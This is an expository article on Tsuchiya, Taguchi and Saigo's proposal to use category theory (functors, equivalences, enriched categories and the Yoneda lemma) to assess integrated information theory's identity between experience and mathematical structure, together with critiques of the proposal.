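# Tsuchiya, Taguchi and Saigo's category-theoretic analysis of integrated information theory

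## What does integrated information theory identify with experience, and what is a functor?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a mathematical theory of consciousness. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published its first version in 2004 and has since revised it several times with colleagues. Its central claim is that a conscious experience is identical to a certain mathematical structure, which a physical system such as a brain has because of how its parts act on one another. In 2016 the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya, the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi and the mathematician Hayato Saigo proposed to assess that claim by asking whether a functor, a structure-preserving translation, connects experiences with such structures. In March 2025 a group of critics set out their case against IIT in *Nature Neuroscience*, and Tononi and his colleagues replied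 in the same journal that the critics' earlier open letter "had much fervor and little fact" (The New York Times, 2025).

### Axioms, postulates and the identity

Tononi starts from experience, whereas neuroscientists who study consciousness usually start from the brain and look for activity that accompanies experience. He looks for properties that every experience must have and calls them axioms. He then asks what a physical system must be like to account for each axiom, and calls the answers postulates.

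Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) presented IIT 3.0, the version current in 2016, in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. It has five axioms. Experience exists. It has composition, since one can see a red triangle on the left and a blue square on the right within a single experience. It is informative, because each experience differs in its own way from all the others one might have had. It is integrated, because seeing the word "SONO" in the middle of a page is more than seeing "SO" on one half-page and "NO" on another. And it is exclusive, because it has definite borders and a definite grain in space and time.

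The matching postulates concern causes and effects. If an experience is integrated, for instance, the system behind it must constrain its own past and future as a whole, in a way that its separate parts do not. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, call the step from axiom to postulate an "inference to a good explanation". Because this step is not a deduction, one can accept every axiom and still doubt that the postulates capture them, or that whatever satisfies the postulates must be conscious.

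### What a MICS is made of

In IIT 3.0, the physical side of the identity is the maximally irreducible conceptual structure, or MICS. Oizumi and colleagues build one for a system of three logic gates, A (OR), B (AND) and C (XOR), when A is on and the other two are off.

A is an OR gate with inputs from B and C. It is on now, so at least one of them was on a moment ago. This rules out two of the system's eight possible past states, those in which B and C were both off. The resulting probabilities over past states form A's cause repertoire, and a similar calculation over future states gives its effect repertoire. Pairs of gates, and all three together, have repertoires too. The theorist then cuts each of these mechanisms into parts by replacing connections between the parts with random noise, and finds the cut that changes the repertoires least. The size of that smallest change is the mechanism's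 integrated information, φ ("small phi"). A mechanism with zero φ does nothing beyond what its parts do, so the theorist discards it. Each remaining mechanism contributes a concept, which consists of its most irreducible cause and effect together with their φ value.

Three gates make seven candidate mechanisms: three single gates, three pairs and one triple. In the example, the pair AC is reducible, and the other six yield concepts. Oizumi and colleagues picture these concepts as a constellation of six stars in a space with sixteen axes, one for each of the eight past and eight future states. The probabilities in a concept's repertoires determine its star's position, and φ determines the star's size.

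The theorist then tests whether the constellation is integrated by cutting the system itself, in one direction at a time, and again looking for the cut that changes least. Here, that cut severs the connections from A and B to C and destroys four of the six concepts. The distance between the constellations before and after the cut is Φ ("big phi"). A set of elements with a higher Φ than every set that overlaps it is a complex, and its constellation is a MICS. ABC is a complex because it has a higher Φ than its own pairs and the larger sets that include neighbouring gates. According to the theory, its constellation of six concepts is an experience, though a minimal one.

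In IIT, the value of Φ for the complex is a single number that gives the quantity of consciousness, and the shape of the constellation gives its quality, or what the experience is like. Oizumi and colleagues compare this to the way a tetrahedron's shape distinguishes it from a cube. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) discuss an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in which quantity and quality diverge widely. A flat grid of inactive logic gates has a Φ that grows without limit as the grid grows, but by IIT's own account of spatial experience the grid would experience only an empty expanse. Barrett and colleagues conclude that high Φ should not be read as "more consciousness" in any simple sense. Even if they are wrong, a test that compared only amounts would leave most of the identity between experience and the constellation untested.

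### What IIT 4.0 changed

The 2023 revision made the existence of experience a "zeroth" axiom and added intrinsicality, the property of existing for the experiencer and not for something else. It also replaced the MICS with the Φ-structure, which consists of causal distinctions and relations. Distinctions play roughly the same role as the older concepts, and relations are overlaps between the causes or effects of distinctions. If someone experiences a body lying on a bed, for example, "on the bed" now has an explicit physical counterpart.

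Albantakis and colleagues also changed the measures. IIT 3.0 measured differences with the earth mover's distance, which reflects how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. IIT 4.0 uses the intrinsic difference, which they regard as the only measure consistent with the postulates. In IIT 3.0, Φ both identified the complex and gave the quantity of its consciousness. In IIT 4.0, a separate quantity, the integrated information of the system as a whole, identifies the complex, and Φ is the sum of the φ values of all the complex's distinctions and relations.

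The relations can make the structure enormous. Tononi and Boly (2025) state in *Integrated Information Theory* that a complex of *n* binary units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, and that the upper bound on relations is 2 raised to that number, minus 1. Three units allow up to 7 distinctions and 127 relations. Ten units allow up to 1,023 distinctions, and the upper bound on relations has 308 digits.

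The identity claim kept its core through these changes, though its advocates now call it an explanatory identity. They mean that the Φ-structure fully explains every property of an experience, not that the two are separate things that happen to run in parallel. How the experience feels corresponds one-to-one with how the distinctions and relations in the structure fit together. Tononi and Boly infer that similarities and dissimilarities between experiences should correspond to similarities and dissimilarities between their Φ-structures. This inference concerns relations among many experiences, and category theory provides a way to compare one system of relations with another.

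### Categories and the levels of consciousness

Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane founded category theory in the 1940s. Students learn about categories first, then functors, then natural transformations, but the motivation for these concepts runs in the reverse order. *Who needs category theory?* (2018) quotes the mathematician Peter Freyd as saying that categories are there so that one can define functors, and functors so that one can define natural transformations.

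A category is a collection of objects together with arrows that run between them. Three conditions apply:

- If an arrow *f* runs from X to Y and an arrow *g* from Y to Z, the category also contains their composite, *f* then *g*, from X to Z. Its usual notation here is *f*;*g*.
- Composition is associative, so that (*f*;*g*);*h* is the same arrow as *f*;(*g*;*h*).
- Every object has an identity arrow from itself to itself, which leaves any arrow unchanged when composed with it.

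The definition of a category leaves open what its objects and arrows are. In *A relational approach to consciousness*, Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021) give a toy example in which the objects are levels of consciousness, such as coma, dreamless sleep and full wakefulness. Let an arrow run from X to Y when X is at most as high as Y. (The paper first defines the arrow the other way round and later switches; either direction works if used consistently.) Arrows compose: if deep anaesthesia is at most as high as drowsiness, and drowsiness is at most as high as full wakefulness, then deep anaesthesia is at most as high as full wakefulness. Each level also has an identity arrow, because it is at most as high as itself. "Strictly lower than" would not give a category, because no level is strictly lower than itself and the identities would be missing. Associativity holds because there is never more than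 one arrow from one level to another, so both ways of bracketing a composite must give the same arrow. Mathematicians call such a category a preorder.

A preorder can leave some pairs of items unranked. Some researchers argue for giving up the notion of levels of consciousness because neither vivid dreaming nor drowsy waking is clearly the higher level. Tsuchiya and Saigo reply that this objection only works if levels must form a total order, in which any two items can be compared, as any two numbers can. In a preorder, one can leave out the arrows in both directions between dreaming and drowsiness and keep the comparisons that make sense.

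Arrows also define sameness within a category. An arrow *f* from X to Y is an isomorphism if there is an arrow *g* from Y to X such that *f*;*g* is the identity on X and *g*;*f* is the identity on Y. X and Y are then called isomorphic. In the category of sets and functions, {a, b, c, d, e} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} are isomorphic although they share no element. Among levels of consciousness, two states are isomorphic when each is at most as high as the other. If two anaesthetics lowered a patient's consciousness to the same level, the resulting states would be distinct but isomorphic.

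### A consciousness meter as a functor

A functor F from one category to another sends each object X to an object F(X), and each arrow *f*: X → Y to an arrow F(*f*): F(X) → F(Y). It must send identities to identities and composites to composites, so F(*f*;*g*) = F(*f*);F(*g*).

Tsuchiya and Saigo apply this to a meter that many clinicians would like to have, one that gives a number for a person's level of consciousness. The numbers form a category, with an arrow from *m* to *n* whenever *m* ≤ *n*. Suppose that meter F reads 10 under deep general anaesthesia and 100 in full wakefulness. In the category of levels, an arrow runs from anaesthesia to wakefulness. F sends it to the arrow from 10 to 100, which exists because 10 ≤ 100. F sends the identity on anaesthesia to 10 ≤ 10 and the identity on wakefulness to 100 ≤ 100. It also preserves composites, because there is at most one arrow from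 one number to another. So F is a functor, at least on these two states. A second meter G, which reads 20 and 200 for the same states, is also a functor, because 20 ≤ 200.

For preorders, a map passes the test if it never gives a higher reading to a lower or equal level. Such a map is called monotone, and *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) treats monotone maps as the right structure-preserving maps for preorders. A meter that read 100 under anaesthesia and 10 in wakefulness would fail, since no arrow runs from 100 to 10.

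The test allows other mismatches between levels and readings. If F assigns 40 to vivid dreaming and 60 to drowsy waking, it puts in order two states that have no order between them. F is still a functor, because a functor only has to preserve the arrows between levels, and the numbers can have extra arrows. A broken meter stuck at 50 would also pass, since it would send every arrow to 50 ≤ 50.

### Comparing two meters

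F and G disagree on every reading. A natural transformation is a systematic way of getting from the one to the other. In general, given two functors F and G between the same two categories, a natural transformation *t* from F to G supplies for each object X an arrow *t*(X) from F(X) to G(X). These arrows must fit together. For every arrow *f* from X to Y,

*t*(X);G(*f*) = F(*f*);*t*(Y).

Changing functors and then moving along the arrow gives the same result as moving along the arrow and then changing functors.

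For the two meters, *t* at anaesthesia has to be an arrow from 10 to 20, and *t* at wakefulness an arrow from 100 to 200. Both arrows exist. The left side of the equation goes from 10 to 20 to 200, and the right side goes from 10 to 100 to 200. Both sides equal the single arrow from 10 to 200, so there is a natural transformation from F to G. The equation can fail in categories with many arrows between the same two objects, since the two routes may give different arrows. It always holds among numbers ordered by ≤, so there we only need to check that the arrows *t*(X) exist.

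If G gives 5 under anaesthesia instead of 20, it is still a functor, because 5 ≤ 200. But *t* at anaesthesia would have to be an arrow from 10 to 5, and there is none. So there is no transformation from F to G, even though the arrow at wakefulness, from 100 to 200, still exists. There is no transformation from G to F either. The arrow at anaesthesia exists, because 5 ≤ 10, but the one at wakefulness would require 200 ≤ 100.

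Tsuchiya and Saigo describe a natural transformation as guaranteeing a lawful relationship between the meters. The law here is weak, since it requires only that G never read below F. G's original readings are exactly double F's, but they don't have to be. A meter with readings of 11 and 1,000,000 would also satisfy the law.

### When two categories count as the same

Functors make it possible to define sameness between whole categories. Two categories are categorically isomorphic if there is a functor F from the first to the second and a functor K from the second to the first, such that applying both, in either order, returns every object and arrow to itself. Categorical equivalence requires only that applying both functors takes each object to one isomorphic to it, and that these isomorphisms together form a natural transformation.

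The two anaesthetics show the difference between isomorphism and equivalence. A small category of levels might have three objects: the state under the first drug, the equally low state under the second, and full wakefulness. F assigns them 10, 10 and 100, and the target category contains only the numbers 10 and 100. A functor K back to the levels might send 10 to the state under the first drug and 100 to wakefulness. Applying K and then F returns each number to itself, but applying F and then K moves the state under the second drug to the state under the first. The categories cannot be isomorphic, because one has three objects and the other has two. They are equivalent, because the state that moved is isomorphic to the one it was sent to. Tsuchiya and Saigo expect equivalence to be the more useful standard for research on experience, since any such duplicate rules out strict isomorphism.

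Equivalence is still a much stronger condition than the existence of a functor, as a pair of unordered states shows. Suppose the levels include vivid dreaming and drowsy waking, with no arrow between them in either direction. Any meter must assign a number to each, and one of those numbers must be at most as large as the other. Say the number for dreaming is the lower. If the meter were an equivalence, the functor K would carry that ≤ back to an arrow between the states that K assigns to the two numbers. Those states would be isomorphic to dreaming and drowsy waking, so composing the arrow with the isomorphisms would give an arrow from dreaming to drowsy waking, contradicting the assumption that there is none. If some levels of consciousness are incomparable, then, a numerical meter can be a functor but not an equivalence.

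## What did the 2016 paper propose, and what would a functor show?

Tsuchiya, Taguchi and Saigo aimed to translate between experiences and the constellations of concepts that IIT identifies with them, a more ambitious goal than measuring consciousness.

### The argument of 2016

In *Using category theory to assess the relationship between consciousness and integrated information theory* (2016), Tsuchiya, Taguchi and Saigo argued that nobody had a principled way to assess IIT's identity claim. Nobody can directly compare an experience with a MICS to see whether they are the same thing.

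Tsuchiya, Taguchi and Saigo therefore turned to a question that looked easier to answer, whether a proper translation exists between the domain of experience and the domain of the MICS. They were looking for "a functor which relates the two domains", a phrase quoted from their paper in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso, Tononi and colleagues, 2026). They postulated that if the translation exists, questions in one domain have answers in the other, and mathematics could settle some very hard questions about consciousness. They also claimed that neuroscientific and computational methods together could test whether such a functor exists.

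The paper proposed searching for a functor but did not construct one. A functor maps one category to another, and Tsuchiya's May 2016 preprint, *What is it like to be a bat?*, still left the categories to future work. Tsuchiya expected patterns of integrated information to be fairly easy to handle because they are already mathematical objects. For experience, the preprint suggested only that some framework from mathematical psychophysics would be useful.

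The preprint explains more fully why we might expect answers to carry over from one domain to another. Tsuchiya cites as a precedent the link between geometry and algebra, which lets mathematicians prove hard geometrical theorems by easier algebraic means. A standard example is the proof that no continuous map from a disc to its rim leaves every point of the rim where it is. Topologists use a functor that sends each space to a group, which records the ways a loop can wind around in that space. The functor sends the rim, a circle, to the integers, because a loop can wind round it any number of times in either direction, and it sends the disc to a group with a single element, because every loop in a disc shrinks to a point. If the map existed, going from the rim into the disc and back to the rim would return every point of the rim to itself. The functor would turn this into a route from the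 integers, through the single element, back to the integers, with every number returning to itself, which is impossible.

Tsuchiya's hard question was whether echolocation feels to a bat more like seeing, more like hearing, or like nothing at all. The plan was to compute patterns of integrated information from the bat's echolocation areas and compare them with patterns from its visual and auditory cortex. If the echolocation patterns were closer to the visual ones, IIT would predict that echolocation feels more like vision.

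In 2021 Tsuchiya and Saigo restated the programme as three subprojects: characterising the structure of experience as a category, characterising the structure of information as a category, and assessing how similar the two are. They thought this more tractable than proposing an identity in a single step, and they devoted the 2021 paper to the category of experience. The third subproject has to assess the degree of similarity because the existence of a functor alone shows almost nothing.

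### Why any two categories have a functor between them

There is a functor from any category to any other category that has at least one object. It sends every object of the first category to a single object Z in the second, and every arrow to the identity on Z. This preserves identities, and it preserves composites because *f*;*g* also goes to the identity on Z, which equals the identity on Z followed by itself. The broken meter stuck at 50 is a special case. So there is a functor from experiences to MICSs whether or not IIT is true, and another from experiences to the category of bus stops, which has an arrow wherever one stop can be reached from another.

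Tsuchiya and Saigo acknowledge that the existence of a functor is a much weaker kind of sameness than the others they discuss. Their 2021 paper gives a small example in which the objects are experiences of a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine. An arrow runs from one experience to another when the two are "nearly indistinguishable" in colour. The example assumes that these arrows compose, but real judgements of similarity may not. Bîclea (2022), in *Phenomenal Holism and Qualia Categories*, doubts that anyone can compare the redness of a crayon with that of a sunset independently of whatever else they are experiencing.

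Ms X finds all three nearly indistinguishable, so her category has arrows between all of them. Mr Y can tell all three apart, so his category has only the three identity arrows.

There are 27 functors from Mr Y's category to Ms X's. His sunset, crayon and wine can each map to any of her three experiences, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 possibilities. All of them work, because his only arrows are identity arrows, and these can always map to identity arrows in her category. In the other direction, the obvious candidate maps each of her experiences to its counterpart in his category. It fails because she has an arrow from sunset to crayon and he has no arrow between his. Her three experiences must all map to the same one of his, so there are three functors, one for each of his experiences.

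Tsuchiya and Saigo take the example to show that the two people's experiences have a certain structural similarity, because functors exist between their categories, and that they differ in richness, because one category has more arrows. The difference in richness is real, but functors exist between any two non-empty categories, so the similarity is not much of a finding. Counting functors doesn't measure likeness either, since there are also 27 functors from Mr Y's category to itself and 27 from Ms X's to itself.

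The test is more serious if the map is fixed beforehand, as it is in IIT, which assigns each experience the MICS of the complex in that person's brain at that moment. This map may not be a functor, just as the map that sends Ms X's sunset to Mr Y's sunset and so on is not. Suppose two reds look the same to Ms X, but the structures computed from her brain are very different. Then IIT's map does not preserve the arrow between the two reds, so it is not a functor, even if some other map is.

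### Full, faithful and essentially surjective functors

Even a map fixed beforehand could pass too easily, for example if the chosen standard of similarity counted all MICSs as alike. Mathematicians have three standard ways of asking more of a functor F from a category C to a category D:

- F is faithful if it never merges two different arrows that run between the same two objects.
- F is full if every arrow in D from F(X) to F(Y) comes from an arrow in C from X to Y.
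- F is essentially surjective if every object of D is isomorphic to F(X) for some X in C.

A functor with all three properties is one half of a categorical equivalence, and we can build the other half, K. For each object *d* of D, essential surjectivity guarantees an object of C whose image is isomorphic to *d*. Choose one, call it K(*d*), and call the isomorphism *i*(*d*): F(K(*d*)) → *d*. Now take an arrow *g*: *d* → *e*. Going from F(K(*d*)) to *d*, along *g* to *e*, and from there to F(K(*e*)) gives a single composite arrow. Because F is full, this composite is the image of some arrow from K(*d*) to K(*e*). Because F is faithful, there is only one such arrow, and we let K(*g*) be that arrow. Its uniqueness forces K to preserve identities and composites, so K is a functor. By construction,

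*i*(*d*);*g* = F(K(*g*));*i*(*e*),

which is the equation for a natural transformation. Going from D to C and back therefore takes each object to an isomorphic one in a consistent way. The round trip from C works too. For any object *c* of C, the isomorphism from F(K(F(*c*))) to F(*c*) comes from exactly one arrow from K(F(*c*)) to *c*, and that arrow is also an isomorphism. Conversely, any functor that forms half of an equivalence has all three properties.

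In the example of the three reds, every functor is faithful, because there is never more than one arrow from one object to another. None of the 27 functors from Mr Y's category to Ms X's is full, because an arrow always joins the images of his sunset and crayon in her category, while no arrow joins the two in his. The three functors in the other direction are full, but each misses two of his colours, so none is essentially surjective. The categories are therefore not equivalent, which matches the ordinary judgement that the two people see these reds differently.

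Fullness also matters to the hope of answering questions about experience in mathematics. Suppose that F runs from experiences to MICSs, and that an arrow in either category means "similar". If two experiences are similar, their structures must be similar too, so dissimilar structures can only belong to dissimilar experiences. Topologists get the same kind of negative answer about the disc. A positive answer about bats requires the reverse inference, from similar structures to similar experiences, which F supports only if it is full. A functor from MICSs to experiences would support the positive answer without being full, but would need fullness to support the negative one. In either case, someone has to show that the functor still holds for bats, which cannot report what they feel. Tsuchiya hoped to build confidence in this gradually, first with people and then with animals trained to report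 what they perceive.

### Matching colours with smells

Tsuchiya and Saigo illustrate equivalence by comparing the colours of an apple and a berry in central vision with the same colours across the whole visual field. The two categories cannot be isomorphic because the larger one has extra objects, such as the apple seen on the left. They can still be equivalent if the apple's colour looks nearly the same wherever it appears. Colour blindness in one quarter of the visual field would break the equivalence.

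In categories this simple, however, two categories can be equivalent even if they differ in much more than duplicates. The relation "nearly indistinguishable" sorts experiences into groups, with arrows between all the members of a group and none between groups. Pairing off the groups is enough to give an equivalence, so two such categories are equivalent whenever they have the same number of groups, whatever the groups contain. Ms X's three reds form one group, so her category is equivalent to one that contains a single experience of any kind, such as a red or a toothache.

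If someone smells coffee, petrol and cut grass and can easily tell them apart, the smells form three groups of one, as Mr Y's reds do. The two categories are equivalent, and even isomorphic, since each has three objects and no arrows except identities. There are six ways to match the smells with the colours one to one, and nothing in either category favours one way over another.

| Kind of sameness | Ms X's three reds and Mr Y's three reds | Ms X's three reds and a single red | Mr Y's three reds and three distinct smells |
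|---|---|---|---|
| A functor exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Categorical equivalence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Categorical isomorphism | No | No | Yes |
| Identity | No | No | No |

Each kind of sameness in the table implies the ones above it. Tsuchiya had already ranked the two strongest correctly in the preprint on bats, where he describes isomorphism as very strong but weaker than identity.

Kleiner's (2024) *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* offers a way to diagnose the problem with the smells. An automorphism is a one-to-one map from a structure to itself that preserves all its relations. Leaving everything in place is always an automorphism. If there are others, some points in the structure can't be identified by their relations alone. Mr Y's category has six automorphisms, because every permutation of his three reds preserves the arrows. His sunset and his wine look different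 to him, but they occupy the same position in the category.

More detailed categories would rule out more accidental matches. If arrows carried degrees of similarity, and Mr Y's sunset were closer to his crayon than to his wine, a set of equally dissimilar smells would no longer match his reds, though smells with the same unequal distances between them still would. With dozens of colours and an irregular pattern of distances, an accidental match becomes very unlikely, but colours and smells that happened to match would still be different experiences.

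### Would a detailed match establish identity?

If researchers measured a large and irregular pattern of similarities among one person's experiences, calculated the MICSs from that person's brain and found the same pattern there, the match would be impressive evidence for some close connection. But Kleiner argues that such a match only means something if both structures were given beforehand. If only experiences come with relations, one can take any one-to-one map from experiences to brain states and declare two brain states related whenever their experiences are, so that the map preserves structure by definition. The same could happen with the 2016 functor if researchers inferred the structure of experience from the MICS, or chose a measure of similarity between MICSs because it fitted people's reports. Researchers therefore have to build the categories of experience and of information independently.

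Kleiner also objects that structure-preserving maps neither explain nor predict the structure of experience, because they relate two given structures without showing how one would change if the other did. The code of a computer game, by contrast, determines the scene on the screen without resembling it. This objection applies to anyone who hopes to explain experience by finding a similar structure in the brain, but it has less force against the 2016 proposal. IIT's calculation of a MICS does not itself preserve structure, as Kleiner points out, but it yields a different MICS when the wiring is different. The prediction comes from this calculation, and the functor is used to check it against experience, which does not require the functor to explain anything.

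*Category theory in consciousness science* (2024) uses IIT to illustrate what it calls the "correlational project", and a successful check would establish a correlation. Hendren and colleagues hold that relational data give only a necessary condition for two experiences to be identical, and the same applies to an experience and a MICS. If they are identical, they must have the same relations to everything else, so a mismatch would count against the identity. Tsuchiya wrote in 2016 that a failure of the two domains to correspond would imply that IIT's mathematical structures are wrong. But a match would not establish the identity, and Hendren and colleagues hold that even thorough and systematic correspondences imply no metaphysical thesis about the relations on either side.

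One reason is that a functor between these categories doesn't depend on the internal structure of an experience. According to IIT, the internal structure of a single experience is identical to that of a single MICS, but in the category each experience is one object and only its arrows matter. A rival theory could replace every MICS with an arbitrary label and use a table to specify how similar the labels are. If the table matched IIT's similarities, the rival's category would be isomorphic to IIT's and would pass every test that IIT's passed.

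Hendren and colleagues raise a related concern, which they call the Newman problem after an argument from 1928. If experiences differ only in their relations to one another, the pattern of relations may be trivially easy to satisfy and may not capture what makes red feel like red. They propose grounding the relations in the inner structure that IIT attributes to each experience. This would solve the problem for someone who already accepts the identity, but it gives no independent reason to accept it.

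## Can experiences be treated as the objects of a category?

A functor maps one category to another, and experiences form a category only if the arrows between them compose. Arrows defined by the relation "nearly indistinguishable" often do not. Suppose someone rates how different the reds of a sunset, a crayon and a wine look, from 0 for no difference to 10. The sunset and the crayon get a 2, the crayon and the wine get a 2, and the sunset and the wine get a 4. If "nearly indistinguishable" means a rating of at most 3, there are arrows from sunset to crayon and from crayon to wine, but there is no arrow from sunset to wine to be their composite, so the three experiences do not form a category under this relation.

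In 2021 Tsuchiya and Saigo took it as clear that the arrows in their example compose, but referred readers concerned about gradual changes to another paper. Le (2025), in *Enriched Categories Applied to Qualia Spaces*, gives a counterexample in which green is similar to turquoise and turquoise is similar to blue, but green is not similar to blue.

Changing the limit does not help much. A limit of 1 leaves only the identity arrows, and a limit of 4 joins all three reds. Both give a category, but in neither can we tell that the crayon lies between the other two. In a smooth series of shades from red to yellow, with every neighbouring pair inside the limit, composition would require an arrow from red to yellow. One can turn any network of arrows into a category by counting every chain of arrows as an arrow, as Le explains. But then an arrow from red to yellow means only that a chain of similar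 shades connects them, not that they look alike.

Even where the relation composes, the category has little structure. The journal Cognitive Studies (2019) invited six experts to comment on an early version of the proposal. One of them, Hidaka (2019), objected in *意識は圏とみなせるのか* ("Can consciousness be regarded as a category?") that extending the example leads to something equivalent to a discrete category, which has no arrows except identities. This is because the relation sorts experiences into separate groups, and keeping one member of each group gives an equivalent category that is discrete.

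### From arrows to distances

In 2022 Tsuchiya, Saigo and their colleague Steven Phillips proposed a repair, the enriched category. In an ordinary category each pair of objects has a set of arrows. In an enriched category each pair has a value instead, and the values belong to a second category that comes with a rule for combining them. For dissimilarity, the values are the numbers from 0 upwards, with an arrow from *x* to *y* whenever *x* ≥ *y*, and the rule is addition. Write d(X, Y) for the dissimilarity of X and Y. The requirements on a category then become requirements on numbers:

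- Composition needs an arrow from d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z) to d(X, Z), which means that d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z). This is the triangle inequality.
- Identity needs an arrow from 0 to d(X, X), which means that d(X, X) = 0.

Associativity holds automatically because the numbers form a preorder. The three reds now satisfy the triangle inequality, since 4 ≤ 2 + 2. If the rating between the sunset and the wine were 5, the inequality would fail and the experiences would again not form a category.

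Such failures are most likely with complex experiences. Hendren and colleagues point out that people can compare faces by size, colour or emotional character. One face might resemble a second in size, and the second a third in expression, while the first and third have nothing in common.

The definition does not require d(X, Y) to equal d(Y, X), so it can handle someone who finds the crayon more like the sunset than the sunset like the crayon. But as long as dissimilarities combine by addition, composition fails if the triangle inequality is violated. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026) presents categories as able to accommodate violations of both symmetry and the triangle inequality, but under addition this is true only of symmetry.

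Other rules of combination give different results. Le lists several that apply to degrees of similarity between 0 and 1. Dividing each rating of the three reds by 10 and subtracting the result from 1 converts the ratings to this scale. The sunset and the crayon then have a similarity of 0.8, as do the crayon and the wine. Composition requires the similarity of the sunset and the wine to be at least as high as the value the chosen rule gives for combining 0.8 and 0.8.

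| Rule of combination | Lowest similarity allowed between sunset and wine | If the rating is 4 (similarity 0.6) | If the rating is 5 (similarity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: take the smaller value | 0.8 | Fails | Fails |
| Product: multiply the values | 0.64 | Fails | Fails |
| Łukasiewicz: add the values and subtract 1, but never go below 0 | 0.6 | Passes | Fails |
| Drastic: 0 unless one of the values is 1 | 0 | Passes | Passes |

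Whether the ratings form an enriched category also depends on the rating scale. If the person had given each pair one point more, the ratings of 2, 2 and 5 would have been 3, 3 and 6, which satisfy the triangle inequality. Adding a large enough constant to the ratings of distinct items removes every violation in a finite set. A researcher who chose the rule or adjusted the scale after seeing the data could therefore turn almost any ratings into an enriched category. If the rule and scale are fixed beforehand, the question becomes empirical. According to a project summary from the research funder FQxI, the project will first test whether experiences and their relations meet the conditions.

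Le says that, in general, a yes-or-no relation between two things gives a category without further additions only if it is transitive and everything has that relation to itself. A graded relation must meet the corresponding conditions for its own rule of combination. Relations among three things are harder to include because an arrow joins only two. Le gives the example of one colour being at least as bright as two others added together, and leaves such cases open in the talk. Le also suggests recording people's answers in an enriched quiver, a network of values that need not compose. This is a safer way to store data, but the theorem that attracted Tsuchiya and Saigo to categories no longer applies.

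### The Yoneda lemma

That theorem, which follows from the Yoneda lemma, is that two objects A and B are isomorphic if and only if they have the same arrows to all the objects of their category. Having the same arrows means that for each object X there is a one-to-one match *t* between the arrows from A to X and the arrows from B to X, and that these matches respect composition, so that *t*(*a*;*f*) = *t*(*a*);*f*.

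Such a match makes A and B isomorphic. To prove this, let *u* be the arrow from B to A that *t* matches with the identity on A, and let *v* be the arrow from A to B that *t* matches with the identity on B. Since *v* is the identity on A followed by *v*, *t*(*v*) = *u*;*v*, so *u*;*v* is the identity on B. Also, *t*(*v*;*u*) = *t*(*v*);*u* = *u*. But *t* sends the identity on A to *u* as well, and it never sends two different arrows to the same one, so *v*;*u* is the identity on A, which makes *u* and *v* inverses of each other.

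Tsuchiya and Saigo think this avoids the difficulty of describing an experience on its own terms. A researcher who cannot say what redness is can still ask how it relates to every other experience. They hope to settle disputes where direct comparison is hard, such as whether red looks the same in central and peripheral vision, or with and without attention.

Tsuchiya, Taguchi and Saigo illustrate the idea with the checker-shadow illusion, in which a cylinder casts a shadow across a chequerboard. Two squares, A and B, are printed in the same grey, but A looks dark and B looks light. The objects of the category are A, B and the squares around them, and the arrows mean "nearly indistinguishable". B has an arrow to a neighbouring square and A does not, so A and B are not isomorphic, which agrees with how they look. The theorem also implies that A and B should look the same if their relations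 to everything else agree. When the surrounding squares were painted white, Saigo saw A and B as the same, while Tsuchiya found them much more similar but still distinguishable. Most people see no difference once the rest of the context is removed.

This test could not have contradicted the lemma. If A and B still look different to Tsuchiya, they differ in at least one relation, the one to each other. Tsuchiya and Saigo concede that the lemma never yields a surprise when there is at most one arrow from one object to another. If A and B have arrows to the same objects, then B has an arrow to A, because A has one to itself, and likewise A has one to B. The same problem arises with distances. If A and B are equally far from every object, they are equally far from B, so d(A, B) = d(B, B) = 0. Tsuchiya and Saigo hope the lemma will be more informative in categories with many arrows between two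 objects, such as "similar in colour" and "similar in taste", though they know of very few experiments that have measured several relations at once.

The evidence the theorem requires therefore includes the direct comparison of A with B. Two shades could each differ by 3 from every other shade and by 2 from each other. A researcher who skipped comparing the two directly would wrongly conclude that they were the same. Indirect comparisons can still be informative where the triangle inequality holds. If a third shade differs by at most 0.1 from both A and B, then A and B differ by at most 0.2. But this inference uses only composition, not the Yoneda lemma.

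### Which experience does Karl have?

Tsuchiya and Saigo quote an objection from the philosopher Adam Pautz about an unfamiliar sentient organism called Karl, who looks at three shapes. Learning that Karl's first experience is more like his second than his third doesn't tell us whether he is experiencing shades of red, shades of green or smells. Tsuchiya and Saigo reply that three experiences are too few, and that the whole collection of relations determines an experience as red, or as the smell of fish. They add that brain damage can remove all colour from part of the visual field, but that they know of no patient who lost red and kept the other colours. By contrast, people often forget a single word. They suggest that colours cannot exist without the full set of relations among them.

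The Yoneda lemma does not support this reply, because it compares objects within one category. Karl's experiences and ours belong to different categories, so to compare them we first need a way of matching one category with the other. The lemma does not imply that objects in different categories are equivalent when their relations are equivalent, although Bîclea presents it as if it did.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Red, yellow, green and blue are at the corners of a square, in that order, with a dissimilarity of 2 between neighbours and 3 between opposites. The triangle inequality holds, so this is an enriched category. Swapping only red and green leaves every dissimilarity the same. The lemma still distinguishes red from green within the category, since they differ by 3, but the pattern doesn't determine which of the two is red. If Karl's experiences had the same pattern, there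 would be eight ways to match them with ours that preserve every dissimilarity.

A larger and less regular pattern might allow only one match, but we would still have to assume that nothing else could have the same pattern. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen observes that large language models can produce colour similarities that match those of normal perceivers, and that this doesn't imply they have colour experiences. The evidence from brain damage could also have another explanation. If the same neural machinery supports all the colours in one part of the visual field, damage to it would remove them together, whether or not relations make them what they are.

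### Redness in context

Bîclea doubts that experiences are stable enough to be objects. He holds phenomenal holism, the view that things experienced together significantly affect one another. In the McGurk effect, what we see changes what we hear, and in the parchment-skin illusion, a sound changes how the skin feels to the touch. Beethoven's *Moonlight Sonata* is a different experience when the listener is in a different mood. Bîclea concludes that "composing" an experience with others changes its identity, which would violate the rule that identities leave other arrows unchanged.

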